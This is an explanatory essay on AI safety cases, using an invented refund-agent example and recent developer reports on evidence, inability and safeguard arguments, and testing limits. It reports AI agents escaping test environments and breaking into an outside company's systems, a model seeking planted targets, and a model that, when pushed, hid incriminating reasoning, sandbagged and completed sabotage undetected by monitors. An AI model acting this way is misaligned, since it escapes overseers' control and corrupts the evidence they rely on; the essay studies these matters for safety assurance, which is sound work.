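# Safety cases for deployed AI systems: what the evidence can show and where it fails

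## What is a safety case, and who asks for one?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The system's developer or operator normally writes it before a major decision, such as whether to deploy the system. A reviewer then looks for weaknesses, and someone with authority, such as a board of directors or a regulator, uses the case to decide. Safety cases are an established practice in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries. Since 2024, researchers, governments and companies have tried to adapt the method to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI at or near the highest capability available at the time.

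*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives that the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope in which they hold. The objectives must concern outcomes. Statements about the process, such as "we tested the system with the best available methods", or about the product, such as "the design follows the industry standard", can serve as evidence, but neither is a claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe and count a missing argument against it. A safety case is therefore more demanding than a file of test results, which leaves readers to work out what the results imply.

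### Why the setting is part of the claim

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses a definition of a safety case from the engineering literature that ends with the words "for a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case's conclusions therefore hold only for that application and environment, and it cannot show that a system is safe in general.

Suppose that a retailer runs a customer-service agent that reads accounts and issues refunds. It handles a million sessions a month, and the company claims that at most 1 session in 100,000 ends in an unauthorised payment or disclosure, which allows ten a month. The claim applies only to one deployment context, meaning the users, tasks, tools, data, permissions and hardware with which the agent operates. If the company raises the refund limit from £100 to £2,000, fraudsters have more reason to target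 the agent, and the failure rate may rise even though the software hasn't changed. If the company gives the agent a tool for changing delivery addresses, it adds a new way to cause harm. If it opens the service to Portuguese speakers, tests in English become less representative of the average session. After any of these changes, the company can no longer infer the claimed failure rate from its earlier evidence, even though that evidence is still accurate.

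The setting is harder to define for frontier AI, because the developer often releases one model to a very large number of people for open-ended use. In Buhl and colleagues' illustrative case, the developer handles this by setting limits in the scope. The case allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and surrounding software, and for some further training. Once the system has used up that allowance, the developer must prepare a new case.

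### A case for the refund agent

Three things are easily confused when discussing the agent. The AI model is the trained network. The AI system is that network together with its tools, safeguards, settings and the software and hardware that run it. An analytical model is a simplified description of the system or its surroundings, used to calculate how they will behave. The retailer's claim is about the AI system, so a good test score for the AI model supports only part of it. A calculation from an analytical model can be arithmetically correct and still describe the real system badly.

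The case is structured as a tree. The top claim is that at most 1 session in 100,000 is bad. Three sub-claims support it: the AI model rarely attempts an unauthorised action, the payment system blocks most attempts, and staff notice the rest. These figures are also invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model attempts an unauthorised payment or disclosure in at most 1 session in 1,000 | Counts from test conversations, in some of which testers pose as fraudsters | Real customers resemble the test customers; the AI model behaves in use as it did in the tests; nobody replaces or retrains it |
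| The payment system blocks at least 95% of attempts | Tests of the code that compares each refund with the order records | The order records are correct; the agent has no other way to move money |
| Staff notice at least 80% of the remaining attempts in time to stop them | Trials in which managers plant false refunds in the review queue | Payments wait for review; the planted refunds are as hard to spot as real ones; staff have as much time for each as in the trial |

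An argument is the reasoning that connects claims with what lies beneath them. The argument at the top of this tree is that an unauthorised payment goes out only if the AI model attempts it, the payment system lets it through and the staff miss it. The rates therefore multiply:

1/1,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 1/100,000

Over a month, this means 1,000 attempts, of which 50 get past the payment system and 10 also get past the staff. This multiplication is a small analytical model, and it works only if each figure describes the right group of attempts. The staff's 80% catch rate must hold for refunds that have already passed the payment system, which are likely to be better disguised. If the managers planted clumsy errors in their trial, and staff catch only half of the subtle ones, 25 bad payments go out each month.

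Each branch also needs its own argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a log records 60 attempts in 100,000 test sessions, and the safety case claims that the rate will be similar in real sessions. The log is evidence for that claim, and the argument is that the test sessions resemble real ones. Safety cases for AI sometimes omit this step. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for putting evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, without arguing why the evidence is enough.

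The assumptions are statements an argument relies on without establishing them. A defeater is a fact or doubt that, if it holds, breaks a step of the argument. Negating any assumption gives a possible defeater. For example, the agent may have another way to move money, because it can also issue store credit. Other defeaters come from reading the tree closely. The tree above has a serious one, because its top claim covers disclosures but the payment system only deals with payments. If the agent tells a stranger a customer's address, the payment system has no refund to block, and a member of staff who notices an hour later cannot take the information back.

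Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 monthly attempts are of this kind. All 200 succeed, which is twenty times the agent's allowance of ten, even without counting bad payments. To repair the case, the company could add an access control that gives the agent only the account of the customer who has logged in. The other 800 attempts concern payments, and the existing safeguards let 8 of them through (800 × 0.05 × 0.20). That leaves room for 2 disclosures a month, so the access control must stop 99% of the attempts at disclosure, and the company needs evidence for that figure. Testing the AI model alone would not have exposed this gap. Buhl and colleagues ask developers to set out their argument explicitly because doing so helps both developers and outside reviewers find such shortcomings in a risk assessment.

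For current frontier systems, Buhl and colleagues sketch a different kind of case, based on an inability argument, meaning an argument that a system is safe because it lacks the skill to cause a given harm. They illustrate it with a much stricter objective, a yearly probability below 1 in 10 million of an event that kills at least a thousand people. The retailer cannot use an inability argument because its agent must be able to issue refunds to be useful, and issuing a wrongful refund takes the same skill as issuing a proper one. The retailer's case has to depend on how the AI model tends to behave and on the safeguards around it.

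A specification states precisely what a system must or must not do, and engineers test the system against it or prove that the system meets it. Suppose the payment system's specification forbids any refund larger than the price of the order. Engineers can check the code thoroughly against this rule, and perhaps even prove that it never breaks the rule, but the system could still pay two full refunds on the same order because each is within the limit. Checking the system against its specification, usually called verification, cannot reveal this mistake. Somebody also has to check whether the rule captures what the company means by an unauthorised payment. This is usually called validation, and it requires knowledge of refunds and fraud more than of code.

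### From nuclear plants to frontier AI

Formal use of safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. At that time, companies in sectors such as energy, petrochemicals and transport generally assured safety by following set rules of product design. Buhl and colleagues write that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on this approach, because a developer could follow all the rules without ever examining the safety of its system as a whole. With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to argue that its system meets that goal. The method later spread to defence, aerospace, health care, high-rise buildings and cars with machine-learning components.

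Safety cases have spread widely, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they prevent harm, and that such evidence is hard to produce. Practitioners mostly consider them effective. Critics answer that a good case is so hard to write and review that many give false assurance, and engineers call cases that rubber-stamp a system "paper safety". The experience of older industries is therefore a reasonable motive for trying safety cases on AI, but fairly weak evidence that they will work there.

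Safety cases came to frontier AI in 2024, when papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues described what they might look like, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research agenda. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for managing the risks of all their most capable systems. A safety case covers only one system, but it must also justify the framework by explaining why a system that stays below the company's thresholds is safe enough to deploy.

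Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older tradition of safety engineering, think that much of this work uses the term "safety case" without the substance. They mainly object that most of the AI literature treats a safety case as a justification the developer assembles once the system exists, largely from tests that failed to find a problem. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in test flights is only one part of the argument. They want AI developers to begin the case before training and maintain it until they retire the system.

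This seems right, but aircraft engineers can calculate a good deal about a wing from its design. If AI developers can predict much less from their choices in training, a record of careful choices will add less assurance than it does in aviation. The retailer in the example also faces a practical difficulty, because it bought its AI model from another firm and saw none of the training. It can ask the supplier for records and write down as an assumption anything the supplier declines to show, but it cannot write the early chapters of the case itself.

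### The position in late 2026

The most explicit recent commitments come from OpenAI, after incidents in 2026 in which its agents got out of their test environments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structized safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which an AI model attempts tasks and receives rewards for the results. OpenAI was still working towards safety cases itself, and describes them as "an aspirational north star". It concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. OpenAI also cautions that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The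 Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Some of the procedures would be useful in any safety case. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, describes a "dissent report" in which a colleague looks for holes in the argument and independently estimates the risk. The training team must then reply. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company is to activate a plan for pausing all affected runs. Together, these procedures are an organised search for defeaters, with the response decided in advance.

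The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks that fully adopting all this would put the field far ahead of where it stood, but doubts that it would be a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is the reliance on listing risks. That worry also applies to the refund agent, since a list of risks includes only those that somebody thought of.

By 18 November OpenAI had gone further, listing safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) among the processes it had introduced. The company also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. Requiring a review is weaker than requiring a safety case, because reviewers can approve a release based on test results without anyone having written down why those results suffice.

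Outside assessors have begun to examine some of the underlying claims. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI describing their first assessments as "complementing our safety cases" and as focused on training and internal use. One of the four, Apollo Research, will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company. It has split the question into four claims that would fit easily into a tree: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Even if Apollo found in favour of all four claims, a retailer would still have to write most of its own case, because the assessors will not have examined its refund tool, permissions or review queue.

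At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a shared industry standard that would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. Like a safety case, the standard would put the burden of proof on developers, but so far it is only a proposal.

The law requires something less than a safety case. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, shows how one developer interprets its duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In California it serves as the company's account of how it assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks, and in the EU as the public summary of a safety and security framework. The closest it comes to a safety case is a commitment to document why a model's risks are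 acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. This resembles a top claim with a list of defeaters. But OpenAI describes the decision itself as "a holistic judgment", which need not have explicit steps that a reviewer could check for weaknesses. Audits may become more common. In September 2026 OpenAI backed two Californian bills, SB 813 on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. But confirming that a company followed its framework doesn't show that following it keeps the risk acceptable. The framework is also concerned with severe harm, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. A retailer whose agent pays out ten wrongful refunds a month causes far less harm than that, and if it writes a safety case, it will probably be because its board,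 bank or insurer wants one.

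## What kinds of evidence can a safety case use, and what does each show?

A retailer writing a safety case for its refund agent can use test results, payment logs, expert opinions and several other kinds of evidence. The retailer wants to know how many sessions will end badly in the months ahead. Each kind of evidence establishes something definite, but predicting that number from it requires a further assumption, which differs from one kind to the next.

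In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and sorted the evidence into seven families. The families overlap on purpose, because one piece of work can often count as two kinds of evidence. The table below illustrates them with invented examples for the refund agent.

| Family | Example for the refund agent | What it shows directly | What else must be true |
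|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Counts of bad attempts in 100,000 test conversations | How the agent behaved in those conversations | Real customers and fraudsters behave like the testers |
| Comparative | The old and new versions of the agent on the same tests | The new version did no worse on those tests | The old version was safe enough, and the tests cover the ways in which the two differ |
| Expert-derived | Fraud investigators' estimates of how often a disguised refund gets through | What informed people believe | Their experience of fraud against human staff carries over to an AI agent |
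| Model-based | A calculation that multiplies the failure rates of the AI model, payment system and staff | What follows from those rates | The rates are right, and the calculation matches how the system works |
| Formal | A proof that the payment code never refunds more than the price of an order | The code obeys this rule for every input | The rule captures what the company means by "unauthorised", and the live code is the code in the proof |
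| Operational or field | Six months of refund logs and complaints | Which failures came to light | Somebody noticed most of the failures, and the next six months will be similar |
| Mechanistic | A pattern of activity inside the AI model that appears when a customer's story is false | The pattern went with false stories in the examples studied | It does so in new cases too, and it influences what the agent does |

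### The seven families in recent practice

Empirical evidence is the most common kind. Lee and colleagues list about forty studies that explicitly use it, compared with six that use mechanistic evidence. One recent example followed an accident in 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cyberattack test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company then built a simulation from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym and planted tempting targets around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went for the targets in 56% of the tests, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, went for them in none.

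OpenAI observed that Astra left these targets alone in this simulation. Concluding that it will leave real infrastructure alone assumes that Astra took the simulation for reality or would behave the same way in both. The conclusion also depends on OpenAI having run enough tests for a count of zero to be strong evidence.

The break-in is field evidence, and it needs fewer assumptions because it happened outside any simulation. It shows that such agents do not always stay inside their test environment. A record without incidents is much weaker evidence, because some failures may have gone unnoticed. Some evidence falls between a test and a record of use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour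 that its developers or users do not intend. Using real tasks removes one doubt about the test, but the comparison does not give a rate for either Astra or Sol, and the flags cover only what the monitor caught.

Anthropic argues by comparison in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. (A system card is the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model.) The company reasons that the new model has no new concerning alignment properties and is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. The comparison saves a lot of work, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5. A model that is no more capable overall can also still be stronger at the one skill that matters for a particular harm. According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, the new model matches Fable 5 on many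 evaluations and beats it on some. Across their 112 studies, Lee and colleagues found that developers often argue that a system is no worse than some baseline without saying how anyone established that the baseline was safe.

Expert judgement usually comes mixed with testing. OpenAI had experts lead an assessment of Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and the tests showed whether the attacks worked. But OpenAI's highest cybersecurity capability level, Critical, refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and somebody has to judge whether a browser and an operating system count as "many". Such judgements are unavoidable, and a safety case should record who made them and on what grounds.

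The nearest example of mechanistic evidence in OpenAI's account is a safeguard introduced with GPT-5.6, a set of classifiers that read the network's internal activity while it handles a request and flag likely cyber abuse. If the classifiers work well in trials, that shows that a certain kind of activity tends to accompany abuse. For the safety claim to hold, attackers must also be unable to get the same help without setting off that activity. Detecting a pattern in a network is much less ambitious than explaining why the network behaves safely.

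Formal and model-based evidence play a small part in safety cases for frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with large general-purpose networks, since people have long doubted that these methods are practical even for simpler software. For now, proofs are mainly useful for ordinary code around the AI model, such as the retailer's payment system. Lee and colleagues illustrate calculated risk with an organisation that accepts a system because its estimated risk score is 0.18 and the permitted maximum is 0.25. A reviewer would also want to know what the 0.18 is a probability of and how far off it might be.

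Lee and colleagues also ask whether evidence is independent, recent, reproducible and representative, and how much of the system's use it covers. The answers often matter more than which family the evidence belongs to. A thousand well-chosen test conversations that an outside firm ran last week may support the retailer's claim better than a year of logs from an older version of the agent.

### Ways to argue from the evidence

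The same evidence can serve quite different arguments. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish them by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond. He may be an infant who can't walk yet, or he may be in jail, or he may simply not steal. The corresponding arguments for an AI system are that it cannot do the harm, that safeguards prevent it, and that it can be trusted not to. (For very advanced systems they add deference, which means relying on the word of a trustworthy AI adviser.)

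An inability argument is the most reassuring of these, because if an AI system can't do the harm in any realistic setting, the developer need not worry about who uses it or whether a filter fails. Clymer and colleagues rate such arguments as potentially strong enough to stand alone, especially if the developer can show a margin of safety, for instance by showing that the system fails even at much easier versions of a full cyberattack. They rate them weak on scalability, though, because a system that can do half of the economically valuable thinking in a large country would probably have some of the dangerous skills too.

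Safeguard arguments start from the premise that the model has the dangerous skill. They require evidence about filters, permissions, monitoring and human approval, and they apply only where those measures operate, so they no longer hold if a thief copies the trained network and runs it elsewhere. Some researchers assume that the model itself may be trying to cause harm, and ask whether the safeguards would still contain it.

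Lee and colleagues draw a distinction that helps clarify the retailer's claim that "the agent cannot refund more than £100". The claim might mean that the payment tool rejects larger refunds, or that the AI model has learned in training to decline them. Engineers can inspect the payment tool and perhaps prove that it enforces the limit. They can only test the model's refusals, and a persistent customer may find a wording that gets past them. A safety case should state which meaning applies, because each needs different evidence.

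The argument from trustworthiness is that the AI system behaves well even though it could do harm and nothing would stop it. Clymer and colleagues identify two main obstacles. One is distribution shift, where the conditions of use differ from those of the tests, for example because real users try much harder than the testers did to get round the rules. The other is the rare input that causes serious misbehaviour but never came up in testing. Suppose an odd combination of store credit and a cancelled order makes the refund agent pay a stranger, and this happens once in 2 million sessions. A test of 100,000 sessions will probably miss it, but in real use it will happen about once every two months.

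### A cyber inability argument, step by step

The most fully worked inability argument is in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, some of whom worked at the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Its main claim is that the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed. Goemans and colleagues deliberately give no number for "unacceptable", because they think nobody can yet evaluate numerical risk thresholds for frontier AI reliably and a number would suggest more rigour than the evidence has. The template therefore cannot provide a failure rate of the kind the retailer claims.

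One safety case template divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. By definition, these two categories cover every possible attack, so the division cannot leave any out. Developers using the template test the AI system only on conventional attacks, which they can list from experience. For novel attacks, they rely on monitoring after release.

The developer then turns "conventional attacks" into specific risk models (also called threat models), each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technically minded person without security expertise uses the AI system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The danger is uplift, which here means that the AI system raises this person to a higher skill tier, such as that of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer has to test at least the easiest risk models, on the assumption that an AI system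 that cannot enable a simple attack will not enable a sophisticated one either. Goemans and colleagues note that governments keep some attack methods secret, so the list may miss an easy one. The assumption may also be wrong, because what is easy for people isn't always easy for an AI system, which might fail at a beginner's task and still succeed at one that experts find hard.

Letting the AI system attack real infrastructure would be dangerous, so evaluators give it proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player has to exploit a weakness to reach a string of text hidden in a computer system. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. Evaluators also need to know how people perform without the AI system. In an invented example, non-experts with only a search engine solve 5 of 40 challenges, and apprentices solve 15. If non-experts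 who also have the AI system solve 8, it has helped them but has not brought them up to apprentice level. The assumption is that anyone who falls short on the challenges would also fall short against a real power station. This could fail if a company that is keen to release its product chooses challenges at which the system happens to do badly, or if separate scores for separate skills miss what somebody can achieve by combining them.

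Evaluators can run the test with a person using the AI system through a chat window, or with the system working as an agent, alone or with hints. They have to assume that the set-ups they choose include the one most useful to an attacker. For example, a non-expert using a chat window might fail at a task that a more skilled attacker could complete by building an agent around the same AI model.

Finally, low scores support the claim only if the evaluators measured the AI system's full ability. Goemans and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. First, the evaluators may not try hard enough with prompts, tools and further training, and a state may be able to train the AI model better than they can by using a private collection of software flaws. Second, the AI model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought frontier models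 were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. Their main check for it was fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task done well. They expected this to reveal a hidden skill, but listed reasons why it might not, such as poor examples.

A developer needs every one of these assumptions to show that an AI system cannot mount serious attacks, but getting it to mount a single serious attack under realistic conditions is enough to show that it can.

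### When the AI system became capable

OpenAI reached that point with Astra. On 7 August 2026, the company said that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Because the developer bears the burden of proof, this statement was enough to end an inability argument at that level, even though OpenAI had not yet shown that Astra had such capabilities.

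On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. A model meets this threshold if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human intervention, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that these flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During this test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In the expert-led assessment, it broke out of a browser's protective sandbox to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an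 ordinary user account.

These are OpenAI's own results, and claiming that a model is unusually powerful can help advertise it. But a working attack is hard to fake through lenient grading, and OpenAI was reporting the two new flaws to the software's maintainers, who can check them. The inability argument in cybersecurity no longer works for Astra, though it may still be sound for weaker AI models.

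This shift began earlier in biology, where OpenAI announced stronger safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached its High threshold, one level below Critical. In cybersecurity, it first treated a model as High in February 2026. Clymer and colleagues predicted roughly this order in 2024, with developers relying first on inability, then on safeguards, and later on trustworthiness.

OpenAI's argument for releasing Astra combines the last two. It has to cover both people misusing the AI model and harmful actions the model takes on its own. The 2024 template covers only misuse, since all its risk models begin with a human attacker. Goemans and colleagues described autonomous attacks as speculative then and left them for later work. After the break-in at Hugging Face, no developer of a comparable system can leave them out.

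OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and added classifiers, stricter treatment of risky accounts and later detection of abuse. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round an AI model's rules), a large improvement on Sol's 59%. But refusals alone would be a poor defence. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures and OpenAI can restrict their accounts. Still, the argument depends heavily on the other layers catching requests that Astra wrongly accepts.

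For harm that the AI model might do on its own, OpenAI relies mainly on Astra's good behaviour, and its second layer is a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's own tests also found a weakness here, because Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its visible reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks without being caught. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the AI model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The findings weaken the 2024 judgement that frontier models could hardly sandbag at all. But they are not evidence that Astra hides anything in ordinary use, and they don't show that fine-tuning,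 the template's main check against sandbagging, would fail.

Clymer and colleagues point out that a safeguard argument still contains a smaller inability argument, because the developer must show that users and the AI system cannot get around the safeguards. This again requires proxy tasks, people who try hard to beat them, and confidence that the AI model has shown its full skill. The claim "Astra cannot attack a hardened browser" becomes "Astra and its users cannot get past this monitor". The new claim is narrower, and the developer can strengthen the monitor, but must keep testing it against more capable AI models.

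Anthropic's releases show the same shift. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also dated 1 September, covers one model in two configurations. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. For those tasks, the claim that Fable is safe for the public has to rest on the safeguards rather than on any inability of the trained network, because both configurations contain the same network. The claim for Mythos depends more on who is allowed to use it. OpenAI similarly planned to give Astra's advanced cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers at first.

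Claims about safeguards depend on the product as well as the AI model. When OpenAI used Astra to power dots, a line of always-on agents, it added an appendix on them to Astra's system card on 29 September. An argument that the model is unable to cause harm might have carried over to the new agents without much change, but each safeguard has to be in place and working in those agents too.

Developers still make claims about capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concludes that the model "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond the company's most capable one. This resembles an inability argument but is weaker, because it shows at most that the new model adds no new danger, not how dangerous the older one is. Developers can also change the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi objects that the same card changed the test for novel biological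 and chemical weapons from whether the model significantly helps attackers to whether it can replace scarce, world-leading experts. The card describes this as a clarification, but thezvi considers it a weakening. He is right that the new test is harder to meet, and a developer that changes a threshold this way can keep claiming that its model falls below it without any new evidence about the model. The change might still be justified if expertise is the bottleneck, but the developer would have to argue for that separately.

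### What the York critics get right

In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues at the University of York criticised this template for putting evidence directly beneath the claim of "no risk" from novel cyberattacks. The evidence is that the developer monitors for new attacks, has a procedure for revising the safety case, and can take the system offline in an emergency.

All of this concerns what the developer would do after a new kind of attack, not whether the AI system could make one possible. The missing argument would have to be roughly that a novel attack would start on a small scale, somebody would trace it to the AI system, and the developer would withdraw the system before the harm became serious. Each of these steps is open to question. Goemans and colleagues do not state this argument, but they do list two of its defeaters: harm may spread faster than monitoring can catch it, and developers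 have strong incentives not to shut down a product.

The complaint is correct, but easy to act on. The developer can add the argument and weaken the claim from "no risk" to one that monitoring could support, such as "we would stop a novel attack before it caused severe harm". It may then find that it has no evidence about how fast such attacks spread. In their defence, Goemans and colleagues offered the template as a proof of concept and explained why they turned to monitoring.

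Their broader complaint, about relying on tests at release instead of on decisions throughout development, has less force against the template. Goemans and colleagues deliberately limited it to deployment decisions, and they say that earlier decisions matter too. Testing the finished system also makes sense when the question is what it can do because, as Lee and colleagues put it, developers discover an AI model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. A developer that removed hacking material from the training data has some reason to expect the model to be weak at hacking, but it would be reckless not to test that.

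The criticism is much stronger for arguments about trust. In the simulation described earlier, Astra left the tempting targets alone, but OpenAI had also trained it to respect security restrictions. If that training included many exercises close to the simulation, Astra may have learnt to recognise and pass this kind of test. The result is better evidence of a general habit if the training included nothing similar. A reviewer cannot tell from the score which is the case, so the model's development history affects how much the test shows.

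Developers already report some of this history. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, tightened isolation and monitoring, and now has an alignment evaluation that can block a new AI model before staff start to use it. It attributes Astra's better behaviour partly to changes in the pre-training data and in how it graded the AI model during reinforcement learning. Anthropic seems to have acted even earlier in the process. According to thezvi, Opus 5 is weaker at cyberattacks and biology partly because the company avoided relevant training. Safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard before they try to contain it, and avoiding the training comes closer to removal than any filter does. But developers mostly don't provide an argument that connects such choices to a claim about the remaining risk.

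Feakins and colleagues offer an alternative that has a similar gap. They outline a safety case for biological and other weapons of mass destruction in which the developer cannot remove all the dangerous material from the training data. The developer instead trains the AI model on human preferences, adds further safety training called deliberative alignment, and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The order of these steps is sensible, but the developer has to measure the effect of each one to establish how much risk remains. Feakins and colleagues mention one such measurement, in which OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that deliberative alignment reduced scheming, meaning covert action against the developer's intentions, from over 10% to under 1%. This evidence about a development choice came from testing the AI model before and after the training.

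## How low a failure rate can testing and experience establish?

The most direct evidence for the retailer's claim of at most 1 bad session in 100,000 would be a long run of test sessions with no bad ones. A short calculation shows how long the run must be.

Let p be the failure rate, meaning the chance that any one session ends badly. If the sessions are independent of each other, the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)^n. For a high p, a long clean run would be a remarkable stroke of luck. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such luck would have a probability of only 5%:

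(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is very close to p = 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean sessions, the retailer can rule out only failure rates above 1 in 1,000. An agent with that rate would cause 1,000 bad sessions per million, while the claimed maximum is ten. To rule out rates above 1 in 100,000, the retailer needs about 300,000 clean sessions. It needs about 474,000 sessions in all if one fails, and about 630,000 if two fail.

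*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the "95%" means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It doesn't mean the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the retailer had reason to believe before the test.

A good agent can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 200,000, half the claimed rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 sessions without a failure. At 1 in a million, the chance is 74%. The retailer therefore needs an agent considerably better than its claim to demonstrate the claim this way. It also has to set the length of the test in advance, because a company that starts again after every failure will eventually get a failure-free run from almost any agent.

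A reviewer who spent two minutes on each transcript would need 10,000 hours to read 300,000 of them. In live use, the agent handles that many sessions in nine days. Launching the agent collects the evidence much faster, but real customers bear the failures, and the record counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a bad session.

### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three depends on assumptions that are in doubt for AI systems: that the trials are independent, that their operational profile (how often each kind of input or situation occurs) matches real use, and that the system stays the same.

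Test conversations are often variations on a theme. Suppose the retailer writes 3,000 scenarios and has a language model reword each one 100 times. That makes 300,000 sessions, but if the scenario largely determines whether the agent fails, the test provides little more information than 3,000 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then closer to 1,000 per million than to ten. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) handles such dependence by adding a second unknown, the probability that a run fails when the run before it failed. The assessor must then state how confident they are that failures cluster, a judgement the simple formula leaves implicit.

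The operational profile is hard to match in testing even when users don't care about the outcome. Fraudsters make this harder because they change the profile in response to the agent's failures. A wording that tricks the agent may turn up once in a million ordinary sessions. After somebody posts it on a forum, 500 people may try it in a weekend. The failure rate then jumps, even though the agent hasn't changed and the retailer's clean test was accurate for the old mix of sessions.

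Updates make a low failure rate harder to establish, even when customers are honest. If the retailer changes the agent every week, each version handles about 230,000 sessions. A week without failures supports an upper limit of only 1.3 failures per 100,000 sessions for that version, and by then the next version has replaced it. Pooling the weeks assumes that no update made the agent worse. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, warned against assuming this even for an update that repairs a known fault, because a repair can introduce a new fault and there is no upper bound on the harm that fault can do. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a repair was to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure caused by the repair.

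### Rates that no test can reach

Littlewood and Strigini considered much stricter requirements than the retailer's. Civil aircraft rules required fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. They calculated that a system that only just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

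They asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should conclude after watching a program run for a time t₀ without failure. The probability that it survives a further time t comes out as

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires observing a billion failure-free hours first, which would take about 114,000 years on a single machine. Starting with strong prior beliefs shortens the test, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. In one of their examples, an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants a median time to failure of a million hours must practically have believed in that figure from the start.

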